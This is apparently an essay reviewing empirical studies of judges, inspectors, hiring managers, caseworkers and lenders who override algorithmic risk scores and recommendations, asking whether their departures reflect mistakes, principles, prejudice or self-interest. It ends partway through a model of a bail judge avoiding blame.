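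More surprisingly, an estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be a little under half or nearly all. The pattern also holds overall, as 15.9% of the defendants whom the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody. Releasing everybody would still have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been free.

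Random errors alone would pull a judge's results towards those of a lottery but not below them, so a judge who really does worse must be systematically choosing riskier people to release. She may be consistently applying a wrong belief, or she may have another goal. Money bail could also explain the result, because the study counts defendants who cannot pay as detained, so their finances help decide who goes free. The less accurate judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the others for defendants with the same risk score, and did particularly badly when they set it.

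A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck does not explain the differences between judges. But this does not show whether judges were making mistakes or following different principles, since both would be equally stable.

Angelova and colleagues looked for private information by training a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only facts the algorithm also had. The imitations of the better and worse judges performed almost equally well, so both groups were using those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from how they use facts the algorithm lacks.

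The judges had some of those facts in a written report on each defendant, which included details that the algorithm did not use. They generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The worse judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these details did little to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, though these notes did predict misconduct. The better judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision.

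The worse judges also reacted to shocking events. When the police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was out on release, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, and the better judges' rate hardly changed. The researchers treat this as an overreaction, because the arrest contains almost no information about the next defendant. But a judge who was worried about headlines would behave the same way, and given that goal she would not be making a mistake.

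### When the judge wants something else

The comparison assumes that the judge is trying to do what the law requires. Angelova and colleagues think this is reasonable because the law gives bail judges a single aim and officials explain it to them. They accept that the method would work less well at sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several aims. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, list remorse and society's sense of what an offender deserves among the things sentencing judges consider.

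Judges who are told what to aim for may still aim for something else. A judge who favours some group on principle, as judges in Virginia have done with young defendants, can look unskilled in this comparison. Suppose that 50 of the 100 defendants are young and 50 are older. The 60 that the algorithm rates safest are 40 older people and 20 young ones, each with a 10% risk, so 6 offend. A judge believes that young people should have the same chance of release as older ones, so she releases the 30 safest in each group. The ten extra young people each have a 40% risk, so 9 of the people she releases offend.

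| Group | Released by the algorithm | Offend | Released by the judge | Offend | Offend if the algorithm releases the judge's number from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 4 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Young | 20 | 2 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 60 | 6 | 60 | 9 | 9 |

This judge predicts as well as the algorithm, but the people she releases include 9 offenders, compared with 6 for the algorithm. The comparison reveals her different goal only when it is made separately for each age group. Among both the young and the older defendants, she does as well as the algorithm would if it released the same share of that group. A judge who was simply bad at prediction would do worse than the algorithm in at least one of the groups.

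Angelova and colleagues ran this check by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also considered that judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crime. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

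Racial fairness is another goal that might make a judge less accurate. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap in release rates than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend. But these judges also tended to be more accurate than the algorithm, so the less accurate judges do not seem to have been trading accuracy for fairness.

These checks make it unlikely that a preference for one of the recorded groups explains most of the result. They are less useful for ruling out preferences based on characteristics the court does not record. The researchers mention a defendant's job and family as factors a judge might improperly consider, but their subgroups cover neither. A judge who releases single parents so that their children have someone at home would still count as unskilled.

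The researchers also surveyed the judges about how they decide on money bail. The less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. This could reflect a mistaken belief about who offends, or it could reflect hostility, which is a goal, although an illegal one. Angelova and colleagues write that if judges have other objectives, they still fall short of their legal mandate, but poor prediction may not be the only reason.

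### Restaurant inspectors who kept to their own lists

Courts are unusual in giving the reviewer one legal aim. Most organisations have several goals, so a reviewer who departs from a recommendation may be serving one of the organisation's other goals. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, examined this possibility in a large American city's inspections department. An earlier draft by the same team (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*) describes the design in detail.

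The department was supposed to inspect every restaurant twice a year, but its inspectors reached only 40% of them. Between February and March 2016 it tried three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own area, a simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations, and a more complex algorithm combined past violations with data from Yelp, a review website. The city took the top restaurants from each ranking, shuffled them, and gave each inspector a single list. It told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants that were more likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

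The inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. The algorithms were clearly better at finding problems. Each violation counted for one, two or five points, depending on its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in the top 20 averaged 6.8 points, while those that only one of the algorithms had ranked in the top 20 averaged nearly 12. The draft reports a gain of over 50%, most of which came from using any data at all. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

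Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, but just 27% of those that only the complex algorithm had ranked there and 29% of those that only the simple algorithm had. Nearly all the inspectors favoured their own choices in this way.

When the city asked why, the inspectors' most common answer was that the list ignored distance. This would be a good reason. The department did want inspectors to visit places that were close together, though it ranked this below finding violations. Glaeser and colleagues therefore tested whether the overrides served this aim or three others that the department might endorse:

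- *Travel.* Inspectors often drove past the opportunity for a shorter trip. An unvisited restaurant from the algorithms' choices was frequently closer than the next place they went to.
- *Overdue inspections.* The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly had gone 181 days since their last inspection, against 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' choices. Chance could explain the differences.
- *Severity.* The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity, so inspectors were not giving up minor violations to find serious ones.
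- *Popularity.* The two sets of restaurants had similar numbers of Yelp reviews and similar ratings.

In the journal version, Kim and colleagues give a slightly different motive. They write that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to consider the organisation's other objectives, but without substantially improving on them overall. This combines two of the reasons for an override, since an inspector can sincerely try to serve a second aim of the department and still fail because she is no better at planning a route than at predicting violations.

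Inspectors' wrong predictions are the most likely explanation for much of the rest. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains, seafood and cheap restaurants. The restaurants that inspectors chose themselves had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the algorithms chose. Glaeser and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive. They think algorithm aversion is less likely, since inspectors did not know an algorithm was involved and reportedly liked the idea of using data. Friendship with the owners is also unlikely, because the city moved inspectors to a new area every two years.

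Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, so the gain might have been smaller if inspectors had visited more of the algorithms' choices. The city asked inspectors to rank restaurants by the order in which they intended to visit them, not by how dirty they expected them to be, so an inspector's ranking may already reflect her route for the week. The four tests also cover only aims that the department would approve of. They would not detect an inspector who left the worst kitchens for later because she preferred short, uneventful visits.

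The team also interviewed other departments, 29 for the draft and 55 by publication. All of them left inspectors considerable freedom to decide where to go. In the draft, over 70% of the departments rated the importance of this discretion 4 or 5 out of 5. The most common reason they gave was that inspectors have private information. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, and that software might not take this into account. The next most common reason was that inspectors can balance several aims, especially travel distance. A few departments mentioned inspectors' wellbeing, since freedom to plan their day helps prevent burnout.

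But the departments that had tried algorithms had similar trouble with them. In one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations. The city in the pilot kept using data-based targeting for a few years and then dropped it.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

If reviewers override only when they know better, those who override more should get better results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used this reasoning to study managers at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work.

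Applicants took an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm marked each green, yellow or red. About half were green and a fifth red. The companies encouraged their managers to consider the colour but let them hire whoever they liked. The measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because companies in this business train people for weeks and then lose them quickly. The median worker left after 99 days.

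The test contained useful information. People hired after a company adopted it stayed substantially longer than people hired before. Among those who had already left, people rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager passed over a green applicant to hire a yellow one, or passed over a yellow or green applicant to hire a red one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. Some exceptions may have been wise, but private information could not have been the only reason for them. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), has the same conclusion.

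Managers might have been accepting somewhat shorter service to get faster workers, which the company would also want. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hired workers and found no sign that exceptions led to higher productivity.

This reasoning needs two assumptions. The first is that apparent exceptions were real ones. The researchers did not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would appear to have made exceptions. The second is that applicants' hidden qualities were similar whether managers made many exceptions or few. A manager who makes exceptions because this month's green applicants happen to be weak will get poor hires through no fault of her own. The researchers use extra controls to limit both problems, but they cannot remove them entirely.

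"Discretion in Hiring" concludes that managers who make exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations are "biased or mistaken", but its data do not separate the two. In the paper's model, a biased manager has preferences that differ from the company's. She might favour people who share her hobbies, which an earlier case study had found to be important in hiring at elite professional firms. A mistaken manager wants what the company wants but misjudges the applicants. Both make exceptions and end up with people who leave early. The company might correct the mistaken manager by showing her the results of her past decisions, but the biased manager already has the hires she wants.

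### Working out goals from decisions

Each of these studies began with an assumption about what the reviewer was trying to do. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that almost all data on decisions do not fully capture the decision-makers' objectives or information. Economists have looked for ways to draw conclusions from such data anyway.

An algorithm predicts one outcome, but a judge may care about others, such as violent crime or racial inequality. The algorithm can then appear to beat her only because the comparison leaves out something she was achieving. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) calls this omitted-payoff bias and addresses it by checking the other outcomes too. In a simulation with New York bail data, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without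 an increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities.

This argument is strong because it does not depend on how much the judge cares about each outcome. If one policy is better on every measure, no way of weighting those measures can justify the other. But the argument covers only the outcomes that the researchers measured, so it does not rule out that the judge cares about something else, such as the defendant's children or showing mercy.

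Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, allows the judge to have private information and preferences that nobody else knows. He asks whether any combination of the two, together with accurate predictions, could explain her decisions. If none could, she must be making systematic mistakes.

For this to work, the researcher has to assume that some recorded facts affect the judge's decisions only through risk. For example, a judge might be more lenient to young people on principle, but care about missed court dates only as a sign of risk. Suppose that, among defendants of the same age, she releases some who have missed court dates, and 30% of them offend. She also detains some who have never missed one, and at most 20% of them would have offended. If she had judged risk accurately, everyone she released would have been below the level of risk she was willing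 to accept and everyone she detained would have been above it, so the people she released would have had a lower average risk. They had a higher one, so she must have misjudged risk, and neither private information nor her attitude to young people can explain the difference.

The maximum of 20% has to be estimated, because the detained people had no chance to offend. When defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, as in the study of bail judges, the estimate can come from similar defendants whom other judges released.

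The conclusion that the judge predicts badly depends mostly on the assumption about missed court dates. If the judge sympathised with people who miss court because they cannot get time off, and accepted more risk for them, the same figures would be consistent with perfect predictions. The researcher cannot tell from the data which is true, and has to argue for the assumption from the law or from knowledge of the court.

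Rambachan estimates that, under his assumptions, at least 20% of New York City's bail judges make systematic mistakes. This is much lower than the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city. The cities and methods differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from how much each method assumes about judges' goals. Angelova and colleagues take the judge's goal from the law. Rambachan counts a judge as mistaken only if no permitted goal would explain her decisions. His figure is therefore a minimum, because the other judges may also be making mistakes that look like preferences.

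Unlike these researchers, an organisation can ask reviewers for their own prediction before they decide. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe an early example from Essex County, New Jersey, where judges in 1977 and 1978 recorded how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Over the next 20 years, the correlation between the judges' predictions and what the defendants did was only about 0.2. A reviewer who writes "high risk" and releases the defendant anyway is probably acting on a different goal, while one who writes "low risk" and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake. The method depends on honest answers, and a reviewer who knows that somebody will compare her predictions with her decisions may adjust a prediction to fit the decision she already intends to make.

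## Reviewers with other values

Judges have long punished young offenders less severely than older ones because they consider young people less responsible. Youth raises an offender's risk score, however, because young people are more likely to commit another crime. A judge who receives such a score has to decide whether the lower responsibility or the higher risk matters more to her, and a large number of her decisions can show which she chose. The clearest field evidence of this kind comes from Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), which studied a score for nonviolent offenders in Virginia.

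### A score for freeing prison beds

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and increased the sentences for violent crime. To make room in its prisons, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and decided to use a risk score to choose whom to divert. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how Virginia's judges use the score, Virginia was the first American state to build one into its sentencing guidelines for this purpose.

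The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, a state agency, designed the score, tried it in six judicial circuits and launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002. It applied to people convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence who had no violent conviction and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that added up points for the offence and for the person's sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. The total was used to predict whether the person would have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms of incarceration as an adult added only nine.

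If the total fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet that went to the judge had a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Diversion meant probation or, if the guidelines had recommended prison, possibly a short jail term.

Judges were free to ignore the tick. They had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only widened the range of sentences that complied, so a judge could send a low-risk offender to prison as the guidelines recommended without giving a reason. Prosecutors also had a large say, because most felony convictions came from guilty pleas and many plea agreements fixed the sentence in advance, subject to the judge's approval. Stevenson and Doleac write "judges" for brevity, and acknowledge that prosecutors were partly responsible for some of the decisions they attribute to judges.

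### What the score changed

Stevenson and Doleac first checked whether the tick had any effect. Defendants who score just below the cut-off are much like those who score just above it, but only those below get a tick. If sentences jump at the cut-off, the tick is probably the cause. This reasoning would fail if officials adjusted scores to get favoured defendants under the cut-off, but the researchers found no abrupt change there in defendants' age, race, sex, record or offence.

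Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The score also affected people far from the cut-off. After the launch, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest estimated scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

So judges did use the score, but they diverted only 44% of the people it recommended for diversion.

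To estimate the score's statewide effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing in the two years before the launch with the two years after. Sentencing might have changed anyway, so they subtracted the change among defendants who were not eligible for a score. They found no effect on the share of eligible defendants who were incarcerated or on the average length of their sentences. In the online appendix to the published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2023), the estimated effect on incarceration is a rise of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.9, from nearly 65,000 cases, so a fall of even one point is unlikely.

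The state intended the tick as a reason for leniency and did not ask judges to be harsher towards anyone else. But judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason for severity. If they send home five more people with a tick and lock up five more without one, the prisons are as full as before.

Crime could have fallen even without a fall in incarceration, because the people behind bars were now rated as riskier, but it did not. The appendix reports that the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years was 0.8 percentage points higher after the launch, with a standard error of 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac tried other time periods, comparison groups and definitions of reoffending, and found no robust decline.

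### Leniency to the young

Judges consistently departed from the score in favour of younger defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones, whether or not they had a tick. The difference is more striking among those without a tick, because judges diverted only 16% of them on average.

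Judges may be responding partly to something other than youth. A 20-year-old gets 13 points for his age, so if he has the same total as a 40-year-old, he must have fewer points for everything else, possibly because of a shorter record. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence, which reflects the offence and the record, removes much of this difference. Even a judge who is lenient to him because of his short record is declining to count his age against him.

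Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the score completely. They kept every real case but replaced the sentences of defendants who had a score. Those with a tick got no jail or prison time. The other scored defendants got the sentence that a model predicted from the score and the guideline sentence alone, so two people with the same numbers got the same sentence whatever their age. They then repeated the before-and-after comparison.

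Under full compliance, the young would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. The actual relative rise was 4 points. Their sentences lengthened by about 12% relative to those of older defendants, while full compliance would have lengthened them by 45% or 53%. (The working paper gives both figures.) The appendix to the published version contains several further estimates:

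| Estimate | Actual relative rise in incarceration | Relative rise under full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23, working paper | 4 points | 15 points |
| Under 23, appendix | 4 to 5 points | 8 to 16 points |
| Under 30, appendix | 3.5 points | 9 points |

The range under full compliance comes from different assumptions about what compliance means, such as whether a person diverted from prison goes home or spends a year in jail. On these figures, judges prevented between two-fifths and three-quarters of the shift towards locking up young people.

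This leniency towards young people can help to explain why crime did not fall. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a court that will not act on it loses much of the benefit of a risk score. But leniency reduces the number of people in jail, so it cannot explain why incarceration did not fall. That happened because judges did not divert 56% of the people with a tick and treated people without one more harshly.

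Full compliance might have achieved the state's aim. In three of the four simulations in the appendix, incarceration falls by between 7 and 19 points. In the fourth it rises by 5, partly because people diverted from prison still go to jail. In the abstract of their *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the choice as less incarceration in exchange for longer sentences for youth.

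### Other explanations

Stevenson and Doleac considered several other reasons why the score might have failed to reduce crime. One is that prison makes people more likely to offend, which would cancel the benefit of locking up riskier people. They tested this by comparing people just above the cut-off with nearly identical people just below it, who served less time. Those above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven. Prison therefore seems to have prevented crime on balance, at least for people near the cut-off, although the researchers found no significant effect when they counted convictions instead of charges.

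Judges might also have departed from the score because they could assess risk better than it did. To check, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model from a wider set of court records. They found that judges were no more lenient to people whom this model rated as safer than the official score did. But the test used only recorded facts, so it could not detect whether judges acted on private information.

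The most serious alternative explanation is that the score was too weak to make a difference. The probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not was 0.579, compared with 0.5 by chance. The researchers' own model used many more facts, including race, and reached only 0.591, so the Commission could hardly have done better with the data it had. With both scores, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth of defendants than in the safest tenth. Still, crime might have fallen by too little to detect even if judges had always followed the score. Stevenson and Doleac did not simulate the effect of compliance on crime, because that would mean guessing what people in prison would have done outside it. Their evidence that judges had a different goal is therefore much stronger than their evidence that this goal kept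 crime from falling.

Judges also used the score less over time. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, but it soon shrank so much that chance could explain it in most periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score. One judge told interviewers, "I also don't go to psychics." Yet even the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the cut-off reduced the score's effect on young people, and they did not reduce reoffending either.

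Many judges did not know the score well. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a survey in which 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. The article summarises an argument by Stevenson and the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin that a judge may take a "high risk" label as a sign of bad character when it is mainly due to the defendant's age. She would then unintentionally punish him more for being young, even if she believes that youth calls for mercy. This could account for some of the 4-point rise.

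A second Virginia score, for sex offenders, also had results that the state did not want. It raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores and left it unchanged for people with low scores. After its launch in 2001, the probability of incarceration for defendants convicted of rape fell by about 5 percentage points, and their sentences fell by about 24%. High scorers got longer sentences, but judges became more lenient to everyone else. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively suggest that this happened because a low score protects a judge from blame.

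The two researchers expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, and conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated how often judges make mistakes. But leniency to the young cannot explain all the apparent mistakes, because Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges also did worse than the algorithm within each age group.

### Ignoring a score without opposing its aim

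Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, in use since July 2020, was meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison, much like Virginia's. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about it, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Nearly all the judges ignored it. They called it "useless," "boring" and "a non-thing". The state sentencing commission's early analysis found that it had not affected sentences.

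The instrument gives each defendant a score from 0 to 18 by adding up points for facts such as age, sex and past convictions. Judges do not see this score. For a defendant with a low or high score they see "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report on the person's background, and for everyone else they see "NA". An earlier version showed the score and how it compared with other people's. The commission removed these details after receiving more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile. Critics feared that the tool would reinforce racial bias.

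The judges most often complained that what remained did not help them. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, judges can learn most of what is in a pre-sentence report by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, the reports already include a different risk assessment. Several judges did not know what the instrument did or where to find its output, partly because the pandemic had disrupted the commission's information campaign. Over half wanted more useful information, such as which treatments work best for people with drug cases.

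Some judges objected on principle. One worried about no longer being able to see the humanity of the people in court, and another, who identified as Black, asked who was interpreting the statistics. A third said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." Pruss treats these objections as secondary, because even judges who described themselves as cheerleaders for risk assessment dismissed this particular tool.

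One objection served the state's aim of keeping low-risk people out of jail better than the instrument did. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days, and a defendant may spend that time in jail. A judge who overrode the program's recommendation for this reason could spare low-risk people eight more weeks in jail.

Of the 86 judges Pruss invited, 15 agreed to take part, and she thinks they were probably more familiar with risk scores than most judges. The study also relies on what judges chose to say about themselves. But its findings fit the commission's analysis and suggest that Pennsylvania's judges differed from Virginia's. Pennsylvania's mostly ignored their score, while Virginia's overrode theirs more for some defendants than for others, as reviewers with a different goal would.

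*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, also saw a score from 1 to 20 after an initial discussion of each report. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

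The score changed the decision in only two cases. Caseworkers accepted it without question when it matched the team's view and looked for faults in it when it did not. They said that it gave too much weight to a family's history or, correctly, that it did not include the current allegation. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. A report's score had no statistical relation to whether the team decided to investigate.

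Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to algorithms, but the caseworkers' values still affected the decisions. One team dropped a report of neglect with a score of 19 after a caseworker pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. Someone who thinks the state should intervene earlier could accept all three facts and still investigate.

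The study covers one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them. The meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, before the pandemic moved them online, so the evidence is several years older than the paper.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals revealed their preferences before making decisions, something judges and caseworkers rarely do. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany and chose between job or loan applicants.

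The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return. The researchers trained algorithms to predict how people would do from their age, education, income and score in a short interview questionnaire. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Leaving both out of a "fair" version reduced measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

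Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. One group decided alone, one had the fair algorithm's grades, and one had the generic algorithm's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the algorithm might lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned money for every correct sum by one of the people they had hired, and lenders kept what one of their borrowers had repaid.

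Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the algorithm, whichever version they had, but they seldom did. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps better than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As a result, those with an algorithm earned no more than those without one. They were also no more likely to follow the fair algorithm than the discriminatory one.

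The grades still affected whom participants chose. Without an algorithm, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair algorithm, the bias against men disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic algorithm, participants discriminated against women and Italians, so human review did not keep the algorithm's bias out of the final decision.

Before choosing, participants had stated which characteristics they cared about and which kind of applicant they preferred. About 51% preferred men and 60% preferred Germans, and people from each country tended to prefer their own. Their choices followed these preferences equally strongly in all three groups. Reviewers with a fair algorithm therefore brought back some of the discrimination that its designers had removed. But the algorithm did not amplify their preferences, though the researchers had feared it might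 by giving biased reviewers a more precise starting point.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion. The evidence for this is incomplete, because nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person, and participants may have preferred the other applicant. The stakes were also only a few euros, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job.

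But when the researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants about their real work, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer instructions on when to override the algorithm.

This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights. If a company's algorithm discriminates in a way that suits the company, the law depends on the reviewer to disagree with her employer. The interviewees did not expect to do that. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is. The interviews do not contradict the experiment, because participants in the experiment had no company to be loyal to.

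### Principle and prejudice

A judge who spares the young and a lender who prefers his compatriots are both replacing the organisation's goal with their own, but most people would defend only the judge. A reviewer acts on a principle, in the sense used here, if she could give her reason publicly, the law allows her to act on it, and she applies it to everyone it covers. A preference for or against a group of people that fails this test is a prejudice. (Whether a reviewer should be free to act even on a good principle is a separate question.)

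The Virginia data contain both kinds of pattern. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix compares defendants who came before the same judge with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence. It also controls for their own risk model, which uses age in years and race. Converted into percentages, the remaining differences in sentence length are as follows:

| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
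|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The first and last rows both show differences that recorded risk does not explain, and the method gives no way to distinguish them. Controlling for the researchers' own model rules out the defence that judges were using race as an accurate sign of risk. It also rules out, at least as far as the records show, the idea that young defendants were safer than their scores suggested. The remaining explanations in each case are private information, a mistaken belief or a preference.

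Stevenson and Doleac call judges' leniency toward young defendants a goal because of how the law treats youth. Every American state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, several have special provisions for offenders up to 21 or 25, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac think it unlikely that judges who follow this tradition are simply bad at predicting crime. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on legal history. The published article is more cautious than the working paper, and its abstract describes the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". No law or tradition that a judge could cite supports longer sentences for Black defendants.

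Judges also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. In the working paper, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with similar high scores, and the difference among low scorers was not significant. The abstract of a later draft, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants. In Kentucky's bail courts, Albright found that recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

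Such a gap can arise even if no individual judge is prejudiced, just as men can get more course places overall when each employment office treats men and women alike. For example, judges in mostly white counties may follow lenient recommendations more often than judges elsewhere. Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the Kentucky gap to regional differences of this kind. In Virginia, about four-fifths of the racial difference in sentence length remained when they compared defendants sentenced by the same judge.

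Data are more useful for checking whether a reviewer applies a principle consistently. A judge who believes that young people deserve a second chance should give one to a Black 20-year-old as readily as to a white one. Suppose she diverts 30% of young white defendants and 15% of older white ones, but 15% of Black defendants of any age. On average she would appear to favour the young on principle, although she favours only those who are white. Stevenson and Doleac estimate the effects of age and race separately, so their results do not show whether Virginia's judges extended leniency for youth equally to Black and white defendants.

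Leniency to women is harder to classify. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may hesitate to separate mothers from their children. A judge with that motive would also spare a father raising children alone, but would have no reason to spare a woman without children. The sentencing records do not show whether defendants have children, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish concern for families from a general belief that women belong in jail less than men do.

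Comparing reviewers with each other can also help show whether their preferences are based on evidence. In the European experiment, German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians. If nationality had been a useful sign of who would do well, both groups should have leaned the same way. A preference that changes with the reviewer's own nationality is unlikely to be based on evidence about the applicants. It could still come from an honest but mistaken belief about one's compatriots. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants to rate the honesty and work ethic of Italians and Germans, but their paper relates choices to stated preferences and not to these beliefs. We therefore can't tell how many participants were wrong about the applicants and how many simply preferred their compatriots.

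## Reviewers with interests of their own

A judge who spares young offenders acts on a view about who deserves leniency. Reviewers also have interests that have little to do with the person whose case they are deciding. A judge can lose the next election if a defendant commits a violent crime after release. A loan officer can lose part of her bonus when she rejects an application, and a shop's staff may have to stay late when a large delivery arrives on a Friday. These consequences do not affect the organisation in the same way, and its algorithm usually leaves them out.

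### Why a bail judge would rather be strict

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models a judge who wants to avoid blame. The judge can set lenient bail, which releases the defendant without payment, or harsh bail, which means demanding money or ordering detention. Either choice can be a mistake, but the public sees the mistake only when the judge was lenient and the defendant then misses court or is arrested again. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out how he would have behaved. If he pays and then offends, the judge looks right to have been strict, so the model assigns the judge no blame. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that lenders are in a similar position, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

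The judge sets lenient bail when

$$\Pr(m)\,c(m) \le \Pr(d)\,c(d)$$

Here $\Pr(m)$ is the chance of misconduct after lenient bail, and $c(m)$ is the blame the judge would get for it. $\Pr(d)$ is the chance that harsh bail puts the defendant in jail, and $c(d)$ is the personal burden on the judge of having jailed someone.

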